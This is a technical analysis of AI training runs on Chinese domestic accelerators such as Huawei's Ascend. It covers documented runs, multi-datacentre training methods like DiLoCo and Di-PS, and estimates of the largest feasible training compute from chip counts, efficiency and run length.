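Later that year, China Telecom announced that it had trained TeleChat2-115B and an unnamed trillion-parameter model on "tens of thousands" of domestic chips, according to Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains AI Model Using Domestic Chips*. The company didn't name the supplier, although it had earlier said it used Ascend chips. Both training runs could have been large. If TeleChat2-115B is dense and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, its training took 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

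China Telecom trained its next generation of models, TeleChat3, on 910Bs with 15 trillion tokens, according to RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* (2026). The flagship has 105 billion parameters but activates only 4.7 billion per token. If both models were trained on all 15 trillion tokens, the other, a dense model with 36 billion parameters, took nearly eight times as much compute as the flagship.

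| Model and date reported | Chip | Number of chips | Training compute (FLOP) | Who reports the run | Did SMIC make the dies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat2-115B, 2024 | Domestic; probably Ascend | "Tens of thousands" | 6.9 × 10^23 per trillion tokens, if dense | China Telecom | Unknown |
| Pangu Ultra, April 2025 | Ascend; probably 910B | 8,192 | 1.07 × 10^25 | Huawei | Unknown; TSMC more likely |
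| Pangu Ultra MoE, May 2025 | Ascend; probably 910B | About 6,000 | 2.3 × 10^23 per trillion tokens | Huawei | Unknown; TSMC more likely |
| TeleChat3-105B, January 2026 | 910B | Not reported | 4.2 × 10^23 | China Telecom | Unknown; TSMC more likely |
| TeleChat3-36B, January 2026 | 910B | Not reported | 3.2 × 10^24 | China Telecom | Unknown; TSMC more likely |
| Index-1.9B, 2026 | 910B | 128 | 3.2 × 10^22 | Bilibili | Unknown; TSMC more likely |
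| LongCat-2.0, June 2026 | Not named; probably 910C | 50,000, possibly counting dies | 1.0 × 10^25 | Meituan | Unknown; TSMC more likely |
| Xing4.1-Preview, November 2026 | 910C | 8,192 | 1.5–3.6 × 10^24, with assumed token counts | China Telecom | Unknown |

The last column is based on Patel and colleagues' finding that TSMC made the vast majority of the 910-series dies they knew of, not on evidence about any particular cluster.

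### DeepSeek's R2 and V4

DeepSeek had a worse experience with Ascend. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use Ascend chips and that it had tried to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 reasoning model, on them. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for running the model. According to the report, the causes were unstable chips, slow links between them and weaker software.

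The failure suggests that a strong outside team could not yet get the results Huawei's own engineers reported. It doesn't show that Ascends were incapable of large-scale training, because Huawei had already described a run of 10^25 FLOP on the same family of chips. It is unclear which stage of training failed. DeepSeek had made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model, and if it planned R2 the same way, the trouble may have come after pre-training.

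Ascend's role in training DeepSeek-V4 is uncertain for a similar reason. When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Ascend, and Reuters later reported that some of the training ran on Ascend chips. Cunningham points out that "training" could mean fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or generating examples, and he finds no proof that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei hardware.

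Timing makes it less likely that V4 was pre-trained on Ascend chips. In the leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder refers to the Ascend 950 series. Huawei released the 950PR only in early 2026, and the 950DT was not due in volume until late that year, too late for DeepSeek to have used either for much of the pre-training. The 910C was available earlier but doesn't support FP8, the number format DeepSeek trains in.

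Even if DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Ascends, the run may not have been much larger than LongCat's. V4-Pro has about 49 billion active parameters, almost the same number as LongCat-2.0, so it would have needed about 68 trillion tokens to reach 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Some plans failed for lack of chips. Silicon UK cites a Reuters report that ByteDance wanted to train a model on 910Bs in 2024. It had ordered more than 100,000 but had received fewer than 30,000 by July, so it couldn't set a timetable for the training.

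### Alibaba's plan to train on its own chips

In November 2026, Alibaba said it was training its next generation of models on chips from its own design unit, T-Head, according to VietTimes, citing the South China Morning Post. Alibaba expects most of its future models to rely entirely on domestic chips for pre-training and post-training. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, so the report isn't independent confirmation.

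The statement describes work in progress and doesn't give the size of a run or the number of chips. Even a very large successful run would be weak evidence of the largest run possible on Ascends, because T-Head's chips and software are different. It would matter more for the supply of Ascends, since Alibaba could leave more of them for other developers, but T-Head would also compete with Huawei for memory and possibly for SMIC's wafers.

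### How far the record goes

The evidence that Chinese-designed chips can complete a run of 10^25 FLOP is fairly strong. Huawei and Meituan each report one, the published details are mostly consistent, and China Telecom describes similar methods on a smaller run. But testing a released model does not reveal which chips trained it. Logs of speed, failures and restarts over the whole run would be better evidence, and Meituan has not published its utilization or failure rate.

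Some runs may be missing from the table. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, a survey by the AI platform Hugging Face, found no information about the training hardware of more than 40% of the models it covered. A Chinese developer could have completed a larger run without announcing it. But companies have a reason to publicise one, and as of 17 June 2026, none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips, according to *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia* (Shen, 2026).

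The largest known run barely changed in size between April 2025 and the end of 2026. Meituan reported using six times as many accelerators for LongCat as Huawei had used for Pangu Ultra, but the two models took about the same amount of compute to train. LongCat therefore raised the record for the number of chips used together, but not the record for training compute. Its chip count is useful evidence about networks and reliability. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be about ten times larger than any documented on these chips.

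None of the runs shows that SMIC can supply a large training cluster. Patel and colleagues note that Huawei could use its 2.9 million TSMC dies in either the 910B or the 910C. Even if Meituan had 50,000 whole 910Cs, the clusters for LongCat-2.0, Xing4.1-Preview and Pangu Ultra contained about 125,000 dies in total, or 4% of that stock. China Telecom's claim to have used domestic chips throughout could be true even if TSMC made the dies, because "domestic" can refer to the design. A large run on 950DTs would be much better evidence, since SMIC is the only foundry thought to make that chip, but no developer had announced such a run by autumn 2026.

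## Training one model across several Chinese data centres

A developer that wants to go well beyond 10^25 FLOP could connect clusters in several cities instead of waiting to fill one site. Chinese telecom operators have tested this with about a thousand chips, and a research group has trained a 100-billion-parameter model on nine clusters at once. Connecting clusters doesn't add chips to the national total, so it makes a larger run possible only if it lets that run use chips it otherwise couldn't.

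### The computing hubs and the links between them

"Eastern Data, Western Computing" is a government programme, launched in 2022, that steers data centres towards regions with cheap land and electricity. Four of its eight hubs are close to users, in Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei, the Yangtze Delta, the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao area and Chengdu–Chongqing. The other four are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. In a straight line, Beijing is about 400 km from Hohhot in Inner Mongolia and 1,000 km from Zhongwei in Ningxia, and Shanghai is about 1,500 km from Guiyang in Guizhou. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 km of fibre, so the one-way delays on these routes are at least 2 to 8 milliseconds.

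Local governments have also built their own computing centres. In a white paper on training across regions, Purple Mountain Laboratories (2025), a network research institute in Nanjing, describes China's advanced AI computing as scarce, mixed and scattered.

The China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI), an experimental network that entered service in December 2025, links about 40 cities with 55,000 km of optical connections. According to Gizmodo, its project director, Liu Yunjie, said that connected data centres reach 98% of a single centre's efficiency. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the model and the number of chips. In one test, the network carried 72 TB of radio telescope data (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2025) over 1,000 km (Tom's Hardware). Two sites training a model the size of LongCat-2.0 in the ordinary way could exchange that much data in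 about six minutes.

Optical equipment can carry far more data than such a run needs. A single wavelength now carries 800 Gb/s, and one fibre carries many wavelengths. In 2024 China Telecom and the equipment maker ZTE sent more than 100 Tb/s between two Hangzhou data centres through hollow-core fibre, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *China Telecom with ZTE demo single-wavelength 1.2T bps hollow-core fiber transmission system* (2024). Capacity falls with distance, but Computer Weekly's *Ciena optics deployed in Meta cable upgrade, JGA Lightstorm* reports 18 Tb/s on one fibre pair across 16,608 km of the Pacific.

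Commercial links are usually smaller. Huawei lists a capacity of 800 Gb/s to 2 Tb/s for a data-centre connection it presented in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Huawei Pitches Optical Network Services for AI Data Center Growth* (2026). A 10 Tb/s link would take 13 wavelengths, so a developer could get one by paying for more equipment and fibre.

### How long the gradients take to cross

With data parallelism, each site holds at least one copy of the model. The chips at a site first add up their gradients over the local network, so only one set per site has to travel. For LongCat's 1.6 trillion parameters in BF16, one set is 3.2 TB. At 1 Tb/s, sending it takes

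3.2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits / 10^12 bits per second ≈ 26 seconds

A reasonable time for the training step itself is 16 seconds. Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE run took 17.2 seconds per step, and CENI's leaders cite about 16 seconds for very large models, according to Particle.news' *China Activates Nationwide AI Network Linking 40 Cities at Near Single-Center Efficiency*. The table shows how much of their single-site speed the same chips would keep if split between two sites.

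| Link between two sites | Time to send 3.2 TB | Speed kept with no overlap | Speed kept with perfect overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Tb/s | 26 s | 38% | 62% |
| 3.2 Tb/s | 8 s | 67% | 100% |
| 10 Tb/s | 2.6 s | 86% | 100% |
| 100 Tb/s | 0.26 s | 98% | 100% |

Real runs would fall between the last two columns. Chips can send some gradients while still calculating others, but a run that splits its batch into many micro-batches doesn't finish any gradients until the last micro-batch. Pangu Ultra MoE used 64 micro-batches, which would leave little time to do both at once. Adding sites also increases the traffic from each one. With the usual ring method, each site sends one and a half times as much data in a four-site run as in a two-site run.

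Mixture-of-experts models are harder to split this way than dense models because their computation per token depends on the active parameters, while their gradients cover all parameters. A dense model with 48 billion parameters would need about as much arithmetic per token as LongCat, but its gradients would total only 96 GB and cross a 1 Tb/s link in under a second.

Delay matters much less than bandwidth here. Even at 2,000 km, a signal arrives after 10 milliseconds, less than a thousandth of the step.

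### What can cross between sites

Other kinds of parallelism exchange data thousands of times per step, so the delay adds up. The next table uses the transfer counts that Huawei published for its 2-trillion-parameter model and assumes that every transfer adds the time light takes to travel 1,000 km.

| Parallelism | Transfers | Added delay at 1,000 km | Can it cross sites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 4,992 | 25 s | No |
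| Sequence | 6,656 | 33 s | No |
| Expert | 4,992 | 25 s | No |
| Data | 64 | 0.3 s | Yes, with enough bandwidth |
| Pipeline | 26 | 0.1 s | Yes |

Purple Mountain Laboratories' scheduling design divides the work the same way. It keeps tensor parallelism inside a server and data parallelism inside a data centre, and sends only pipeline traffic over long distances. The laboratory estimates that pipeline traffic needs tens of gigabits per second, compared with hundreds for data parallelism on a thousand-chip cluster.

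That advantage shrinks in a very large run, because pipeline traffic grows with the number of tokens in a batch, while gradient traffic depends only on the size of the model. If each token's activations consist of 8,192 two-byte numbers, a batch of 25 million tokens sends 0.4 TB in each direction, an eighth of LongCat's gradients. A batch of 200 million, which a cluster of 50,000 chips might need to stay busy, sends 3.3 TB, about as much as the gradients. Pipeline parallelism then saves no bandwidth, although it still spreads the traffic over the whole step. It also makes each site depend on the other for every micro-batch, so a fault at one stops both.

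### Training with fewer exchanges

Developers can avoid most of this traffic by letting each site train alone for a while. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ, and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps with an ordinary optimizer, exchanging nothing with the others.
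3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The difference, Δ, summarises what it learned.
4. The sites average their differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M, where M is the number of sites.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer applies the average to the old parameters. It has momentum, meaning that it also carries forward part of its earlier updates.
6. Every site receives the new parameters and starts again from step 2.

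If the data centres synchronised every 64 steps (H = 64) and each step took 16 seconds, LongCat's 3.2 TB would cross the link between them once every 17 minutes. Average traffic would fall from 1.6 Tb/s to 25 Gb/s. But each transfer would still take 26 seconds on a 1 Tb/s link, and the chips would wait until it finished.

Streaming DiLoCo removes most of that wait by dividing the model into fragments and synchronising them in turn. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) uses 24 fragments and sends one at each step. The sites keep training while the fragment is in transit and apply the result two steps later. For LongCat, a fragment would be 133 GB and need a steady 67 Gb/s, less than a tenth of the capacity of one modern optical wavelength.

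Compression reduces the traffic further. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports a small language-model test on two machines, in which ordinary data parallelism reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 34.1. DiLoCo with 128 steps between exchanges (H = 128) sent 94 GB and reached 35.4, while a compressed version sent 6.7 GB and reached 35.5. Raising H to 512 without compression was worse than compressing on both measures, sending 23.6 GB and reaching 36.4.

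These methods also limit the damage from failures, which could help even at a single site. In Decoupled DiLoCo, groups of chips called learners train without waiting for one another. A central program merges whichever updates arrive in time, and a learner that has failed catches up later. Douillard and colleagues simulated 150,000 chips that each fail once a year, about six times as often as the H100s in Meta's Llama 3 run. Ordinary training that can drop failed chips and continue did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 98% for training split among eight learners.

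The effect could be larger on a cluster with slow recovery. At Meta's failure rate, with one-minute checkpoints and ten-minute restarts, 100,000 chips in one group would have an uptime of about 56%. Eight groups of 12,500 would each have an uptime of about 87%, so the same chips would do about 50% more computation.

### The cost in model quality

Even when a run loses no time, the model's quality can suffer because its copies drift apart between exchanges. The largest documented production run using these methods is Chinese. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens over 33 days, using up to nine clusters. The researchers come mainly from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the National University of Defense Technology. The table shows how these methods compared with ordinary data parallelism in their controlled tests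 and in Google's.

| Test | Model | Data parallelism | Low-communication training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues | 5 billion parameters, dense, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1 (average of text tests) | 69.8 |
| Douillard and colleagues | 2.8 billion active parameters, mixture of experts, 170 billion tokens | 68.4 (average of text tests) | 67.9 |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | 14 billion parameters, 16 simulated clusters | 77.1 (knowledge), 70.3 (reading) and 69.4 (reasoning) | 76.1, 68.2 and 72.6 |
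| Li, Chen and colleagues | 100 billion parameters, dense, 2.3 trillion tokens | Not run | No comparison possible |

The measured drops in score are small, and some scores improved. Plain DiLoCo did worse than Di-PS on the 14-billion-parameter model, losing 3.7 points on the knowledge test and 5.8 on reading. That experiment probably continued training an existing model, since the scores are too high for a short run from scratch. It may therefore understate the damage to a full pre-training run.

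Google's 5-billion-parameter comparison used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/300 of LongCat's training compute. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a review of the field, cites research in which DiLoCo improved with model size and sometimes beat data parallelism. If that trend continues, the loss from using DiLoCo would be negligible at 10^25 FLOP, but nobody has published a controlled comparison near that size.

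The 100-billion-parameter run took about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on all seven benchmarks reported, with less than a quarter of the training compute. This shows that training across clusters can produce a capable model, but not how much the method reduces performance, because better data or a head start from an earlier model could account for the result.

### Chinese long-distance trials

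China Telecom has run the best-documented tests of ordinary synchronised training. In one, it trained a 175-billion-parameter model with GPT-3's design on 1,024 GPUs over 120 km of installed fibre in Tianjin. Training ran at more than 95% of single-site speed with either pipeline or data parallelism, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster*. Losing one 800 Gb/s wavelength cut efficiency by over 40%, and a fibre break of more than 100 milliseconds could stop the run. The company therefore uses optical switches that restore a connection within 50 milliseconds.

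A second trial trained a model of 177 billion parameters over a 500 km loop between Tianjin and Beijing. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* reports an efficiency of 97% to 99%. The link carried 3.2 Tb/s, 1/32 of the bandwidth on the computing side. The model's gradients would cross it in about 0.9 seconds, so the reported efficiency is plausible for training steps of 30 to 90 seconds, even without overlapping communication with computation. LongCat's gradients are nine times as large and would take about 8 seconds to cross the same link.

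Huawei took part in a third test, which may overlap with the first. In *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*, Lei, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a loss of 3% with 1,024 GPUs in two data centres 120 km apart. They changed the averaging method to keep more traffic inside each centre, adjusted how fast individual servers send data, and gave urgent packets priority.

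| Trial | Distance | Chips | Model | Speed kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, Tianjin | 120 km | 1,024 | 175 billion parameters | Over 95% |
| China Telecom and Huawei | 120 km | 1,024 | Not stated | 97% |
| China Telecom, Tianjin–Beijing | 500 km loop | 1,024 | 177 billion parameters | 97–99% |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, China Telecom and China Unicom | 1,500 km | Mixed types | Not stated | Not stated |
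| CENI | About 2,000 km | Not stated | "Very large" | 98%, according to its leaders |
| Di-PS | Nine clusters, distances not stated | Up to 10,112 | 100 billion parameters | About 94% |

The loops are a fair test of delay and optical equipment, but not of running two distant sites with separate staff, power and failures. Di-PS is better evidence on running separate sites. Its clusters used links of only 10 to 25 Gb/s and exchanged parameters about every two hours. For the slowest cluster, an exchange took 195 seconds to send, 110 to update and 135 to receive, which together made up 6% of the interval. The newest cluster failed 31 times in 33 days while the others kept training.

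The same setup would work poorly for LongCat, which is 16 times as large. Each exchange would take 16 times as long, almost two hours, which is as long as the training between exchanges. The operators would need many more servers to merge the updates, faster links, or Google's method of sending the model in fragments.

### Chips from different makers

In synchronised training, each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes. If a developer gave equal work to equal numbers of 910Cs and 950DTs in BF16, the 910Cs would sit idle until the 950DTs finished, and the chips would reach about 77% of their combined peak. The developer can correct this by giving the faster chips more layers or more data. Chips from different makers also use separate communication libraries, which may not be able to exchange data directly, and their kernels round numbers differently.

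Purple Mountain Laboratories proposes assigning layers to chips according to each chip's measured speed, memory and bandwidth. Its software copies data from the accelerator to ordinary memory and has the CPU send it, so that communication does not compete with computation for the accelerator's resources. This method suits occasional pipeline traffic but would be far too slow for tensor parallelism.

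Low-communication training is a simpler way to mix chips, because each cluster can keep its own software and needs to share only parameters. The peak speeds in Di-PS work out to about 220, 370 and 510 trillion FLOP/s per chip, so the run probably combined at least three types. The middle figure would fit an Ascend 910B. But Li, Chen and colleagues don't name the makers, and they use "NPU" for Nvidia's chips too, so the run doesn't prove training across several Chinese brands. Cunningham considers the public evidence for such training limited. Existing Chinese platforms for mixed hardware mostly give each type of chip separate jobs.

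Differences in speed between clusters cause problems even when the clusters rarely exchange updates, because a slow cluster sends updates based on old parameters. In the Di-PS tests, a simple asynchronous version of DiLoCo failed to train a 1-billion-parameter model properly. The team fixed this by weighting each cluster's update by the number of tokens it had processed and rejecting unusually large updates. Google found a similar problem when it combined two generations of its chips. Merging updates as soon as they arrived cut the average text score from 54.4 to 51.4, and waiting briefly for updates from more learners raised it to 55.3.

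Chinese companies other than Huawei have also shipped many accelerators. Cunningham estimates that Cambricon shipped 142,000 in 2025, and Iluvatar CoreX had reportedly delivered about 52,000 by the middle of that year. To use these chips, a developer would have to rewrite and tune its model for each brand, and the Shenzhen team's work on DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how much speed an untuned model can lose on a single brand. A ceiling defined by Huawei's Ascends also excludes these other chips.

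### Why American developers pool sites

American companies have already spread very large training runs across several sites. Google's 2023 technical report on its first Gemini models describes synchronised training across multiple data centres, with model parallelism inside each group of chips and data parallelism between groups. NVIDIA's NeMo software has supported training across data centres since version 25.02. Smaller customers can now buy something similar. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial GPU cluster that spans two sites 83 km apart.

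These projects usually start because no single site has enough power, land or permits. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* gives this as the reason for Google's new Virgo network, which is meant to run a whole campus as a single system. Fibre networks are also expanding. Zayo, an American company, is building more than 8,000 miles of new routes, with Nvidia as an early customer (Casper, 2026, *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic*).

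China is short of accelerators rather than power. A single one-gigawatt campus could power every 950DT that Huawei is expected to make in 2026. There is also space for large domestic clusters outside Huawei's projects. Feng reported in February 2026 that a state-backed site in Zhengzhou, built by the supercomputer maker Sugon, had room for more than 30,000 accelerators.

### How much pooling could add

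Pooling chips helps most when they are already installed in different places. The next table assumes the same 6% loss as in the Di-PS run, similar chips at every site and no loss of model quality.

| Starting cluster | Chips added from other sites | Computing power compared with the starting cluster |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's 50,000 chips | 50,000 at its second site | 1.9 times |
| A developer's 100,000 chips | 118,000 that telecom operators are buying | 2.0 times |
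| A developer's 100,000 chips | All other 950DTs made in 2026 | 3.0 times |
| 25,000 chips at one of China Mobile's planned sites | 150,000 at the other six | 6.6 times |

The last row looks impressive because China Mobile's plan would put so few chips at each site. If the company put them all in one place, it could get slightly more computing from the same chips and wouldn't need the extra software. The third row would require all the other owners to give up their chips for the length of the run.

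A well-placed developer could reasonably expect at most about a twofold gain in 2027, and only with help from the operators or the state. Purple Mountain Laboratories expects developers of general-purpose models to prefer a single site and, if they must split a run, to use no more than three sites that are close together and have the same hardware. It designed its system for companies adapting existing models on a few dozen chips.

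Developers may also be able to use clusters that serve users at night, when they have spare capacity, because Decoupled DiLoCo lets learners join and leave during a run. In one Google test on a 2-billion-parameter model, the number of learners rose from four to 16 for half of the computation. Training time fell by 38%, compared with 20% for data parallelism. A site like the one DeepSeek plans in Inner Mongolia, with 160,000 chips for serving users, could contribute to a run while staying in service.

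## Calculating the largest feasible run

The size of a developer's largest run is the number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × MFU × uptime share × run length in seconds, whether the chips are at one site or several. With middle values for each factor, a cluster in place at the end of 2027 could complete a run of about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Favourable but plausible values would raise that to about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The number of chips matters most, but a developer can change the length of the run most easily.

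### How long a run can last

A cluster does twice as much work in 200 days as in 100, yet developers seldom train a model for more than a few months. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, explained this with a simple model. A developer with a fixed budget wants to finish by a deadline, T. If it buys chips and starts training at time S, the computation it gets by the deadline is proportional to

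e^(g × S) × (T − S)

where g is the annual rate at which a dollar buys more useful computation. A later start means better hardware but less time to use it. The product is largest when T − S = 1/g, so faster progress favours shorter runs. A developer that trains for longer than this will lose to a competitor that starts later and finishes on the same day.

| What improves while the developer waits | g per year | Longest worthwhile run |
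|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| The same, with new chips added during the run | – | 10.2 months |

Epoch AI later updated the inputs, assuming that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power. The limit is then 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. In Epoch AI's data on 38 large language models, training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027.

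*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* argues that two of the model's assumptions are false. Past training runs fit all of the model's upper bounds except the shortest, but the data do not support its account of how researchers choose a run's length. A reply to the post defends a limit of about a year but accepts that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late.

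The model also suggests that developers lose little by stopping well short of the limit. Compared with the best possible run ending on the same day, a run of length ℓ delivers

(ℓ/L) × e^(1 − ℓ/L)

as much useful computation, where L is the limit. If L is 8.6 months, a 180-day run delivers 94% and a 100-day run 71%. Extending a run from 100 to 180 days therefore adds 80% to its raw FLOP but only about a third to its useful computation, because the developer has to start with older methods.

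Chinese developers have some reasons to train for longer. Sevilla and colleagues note that a developer renting a small part of the available hardware should wait, then train briefly on many chips. That is hardly an option with the Ascend 950DT, because too few are available to rent. Waiting for Huawei's next chip, the 960DT, is also unattractive. It should be about twice as fast, so a developer planning a 180-day run would gain by waiting only if it could get the same number of 960DTs within 90 days. Customers who ordered 950DTs in late 2026 faced a wait of about a year.

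A long run occupies chips that a developer also needs for experiments and for serving users. If the final run uses a fifth of the cluster's annual computing, it can run on the whole cluster for only 73 days. A run of 100 days is therefore a reasonable central case, and 180 days suits a developer that gives one model priority over nearly everything else.

### Runs on 50,000 to 256,000 chips

At Huawei's announced FP8 speed of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, 50,000 950DTs have a combined peak of 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. With an MFU of 30% and an uptime share of 75%, they average

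5 × 10^19 × 0.30 × 0.75 = 1.125 × 10^19 useful FLOP/s

The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, so it reaches 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the 10^26 threshold. Under the same assumptions, 160,000 chips would reach 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and 256,000 chips running for 180 days would reach 9.0 × 10^26. Training in BF16, which runs at half the speed, would halve each result.

These results are probably too high. The 30% MFU comes from a Huawei run in BF16 on chips that cannot do FP8 arithmetic, and it may not hold in FP8. The next table therefore adds a more cautious calculation, using the speeds of the 950DT in Huawei's training system (919 trillion FLOP/s in FP8 and 486 trillion in BF16). For MFU and uptime share, it takes the middle of the plausible ranges for large Ascend clusters, which is an MFU of 18% in FP8 or 25% in BF16 and an uptime share of 65%.

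| Chips | Days | FP8 at 30% MFU, 75% uptime | BF16 at 30% MFU, 75% uptime | FP8, middle values | BF16, middle values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100 | 9.7 × 10^25 | 4.9 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| 50,000 | 180 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 8.7 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^25 | 6.1 × 10^25 |
| 160,000 | 100 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 160,000 | 180 | 5.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
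| 256,000 | 100 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 256,000 | 180 | 9.0 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 4.3 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

With the middle values, FP8 increases the size of a run by about a third instead of doubling it. For a developer that cannot make FP8 work, the largest feasible run would therefore be about a quarter smaller.

The table favors the largest clusters because it uses the same uptime share for clusters of every size. If each Ascend failed as often as each H100 in Meta's Llama 3 run, a cluster of 256,000 chips would have a failure every 12 minutes. With one-minute checkpoints and ten-minute restarts, its uptime share would be only 32%, compared with 70% for 50,000 chips, so five times as many chips would do only 2.3 times as much work.

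With ten-second checkpoints and three-minute restarts, the larger cluster's uptime would be 67%. Reaching 75% uptime on 256,000 chips would require either low-communication training across separate groups of chips or hardware more reliable than Meta's.

### How long a run the size of Kimi K3's would take

Cunningham's estimate of 49 days for a K3-sized run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP on 50,000 950DTs is a useful check on the method. Each chip would average

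2.4 × 10^25 / (50,000 × 49 × 86,400) ≈ 1.13 × 10^14 FLOP/s

At 30% MFU and 75% uptime, this implies a peak of about 500 trillion FLOP/s, which fits the chip's BF16 speed. The same assumptions with the announced FP8 speed would give 25 days. The number format therefore accounts for the twofold difference between his estimate and the optimistic FP8 calculation.

| Assumptions for 50,000 950DTs | Useful FLOP/s per chip | Days for 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
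|---|---|---|
| FP8 at the announced speed, 30% MFU, 75% uptime | 225 trillion | 25 |
| BF16 at half that speed, 30% MFU, 75% uptime | 113 trillion | 49 |
| FP8, middle values | 108 trillion | 52 |
| BF16, middle values | 79 trillion | 70 |
| BF16, 15% MFU, 45% uptime | 33 trillion | 169 |

The middle FP8 case comes within three days of Cunningham's estimate because it assumes a faster number format but a lower efficiency, and these differences nearly cancel. The agreement is therefore weak evidence for either set of inputs, though 50 to 70 days is a sensible central estimate.

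Cunningham's full range of 33 to 146 days is wider than uptime alone can explain, since varying uptime from 40% to 75% at a constant MFU would give 49 to 93 days. Finishing in 33 days at 75% uptime would take a BF16 MFU of about 45%, well above the 34% that the Shenzhen team reported for post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The 146-day estimate is more plausible, because at 40% uptime it implies an MFU of about 19%.

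He also estimates that the run would need 27,000 chips to finish in 90 days or 81,000 to finish in 30. Both come to about 2.4 million chip-days, so he assumes that a larger cluster is just as efficient. At Meta's failure rate and with ordinary recovery, uptime would fall from 80% on 27,000 chips to 61% on 81,000. If the 90-day estimate is right, the larger cluster would need about 39 days instead of 30.

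### Chips needed for 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP

Dividing the size of a run by the useful work that one chip does in the available time gives the number of chips it needs:

chips = C / (peak FLOP/s × MFU × uptime share × seconds)

| Chip and assumptions | 10^26 in 100 days | 10^26 in 180 days | 10^27 in 100 days | 10^27 in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT, FP8 at the announced speed, 30% MFU, 75% uptime | 51,000 | 29,000 | 514,000 | 286,000 |
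| 950DT, BF16 at half that speed, 30% MFU, 75% uptime | 103,000 | 57,000 | 1,030,000 | 572,000 |
| 950DT, FP8, middle values | 108,000 | 60,000 | 1,080,000 | 598,000 |
| 950DT, BF16, middle values | 147,000 | 81,000 | 1,470,000 | 814,000 |
| 960DT, FP8, middle values | 49,000 | 27,000 | 495,000 | 275,000 |

A single well-supplied developer could carry out a training run of 10^26 FLOP. With the middle FP8 values, the run would need roughly 60,000 to 110,000 950DTs, and the upper figure is about a third of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need nearly twice that expected output, even if it lasted 180 days.

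Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that its new system can support large-scale training of models with up to 10 trillion parameters. If such a model activated the same share of its parameters as Kimi K3, it would use about 370 billion per token, and training it on 35 trillion tokens would take 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A single Atlas 960 system of 4,096 chips may have enough memory to hold the model, but would need more than two and a half years to train it at the middle efficiency, so pre-training would require many such systems. A cluster of 75,000 950DTs could complete the training in about 112 days.

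### If all of Huawei's 2026 output trained one model

Huawei's total output in a year sets an upper bound on any training run that uses that year's chips. The table uses Epoch AI's production estimates and the middle efficiency values. It assumes FP8 for both versions of the 950 and BF16 for the 910C. It also assumes the 950PR runs at 804 trillion FLOP/s, the speed of the cut-down version that Huawei sells.

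| Chip | Number made in 2026 | FLOP in 100 days | FLOP in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | 320,000 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 5.4 × 10^26 |
| 950PR | 750,000 | 6.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| 910C | 430,000 | 4.7 × 10^26 | 8.5 × 10^26 |
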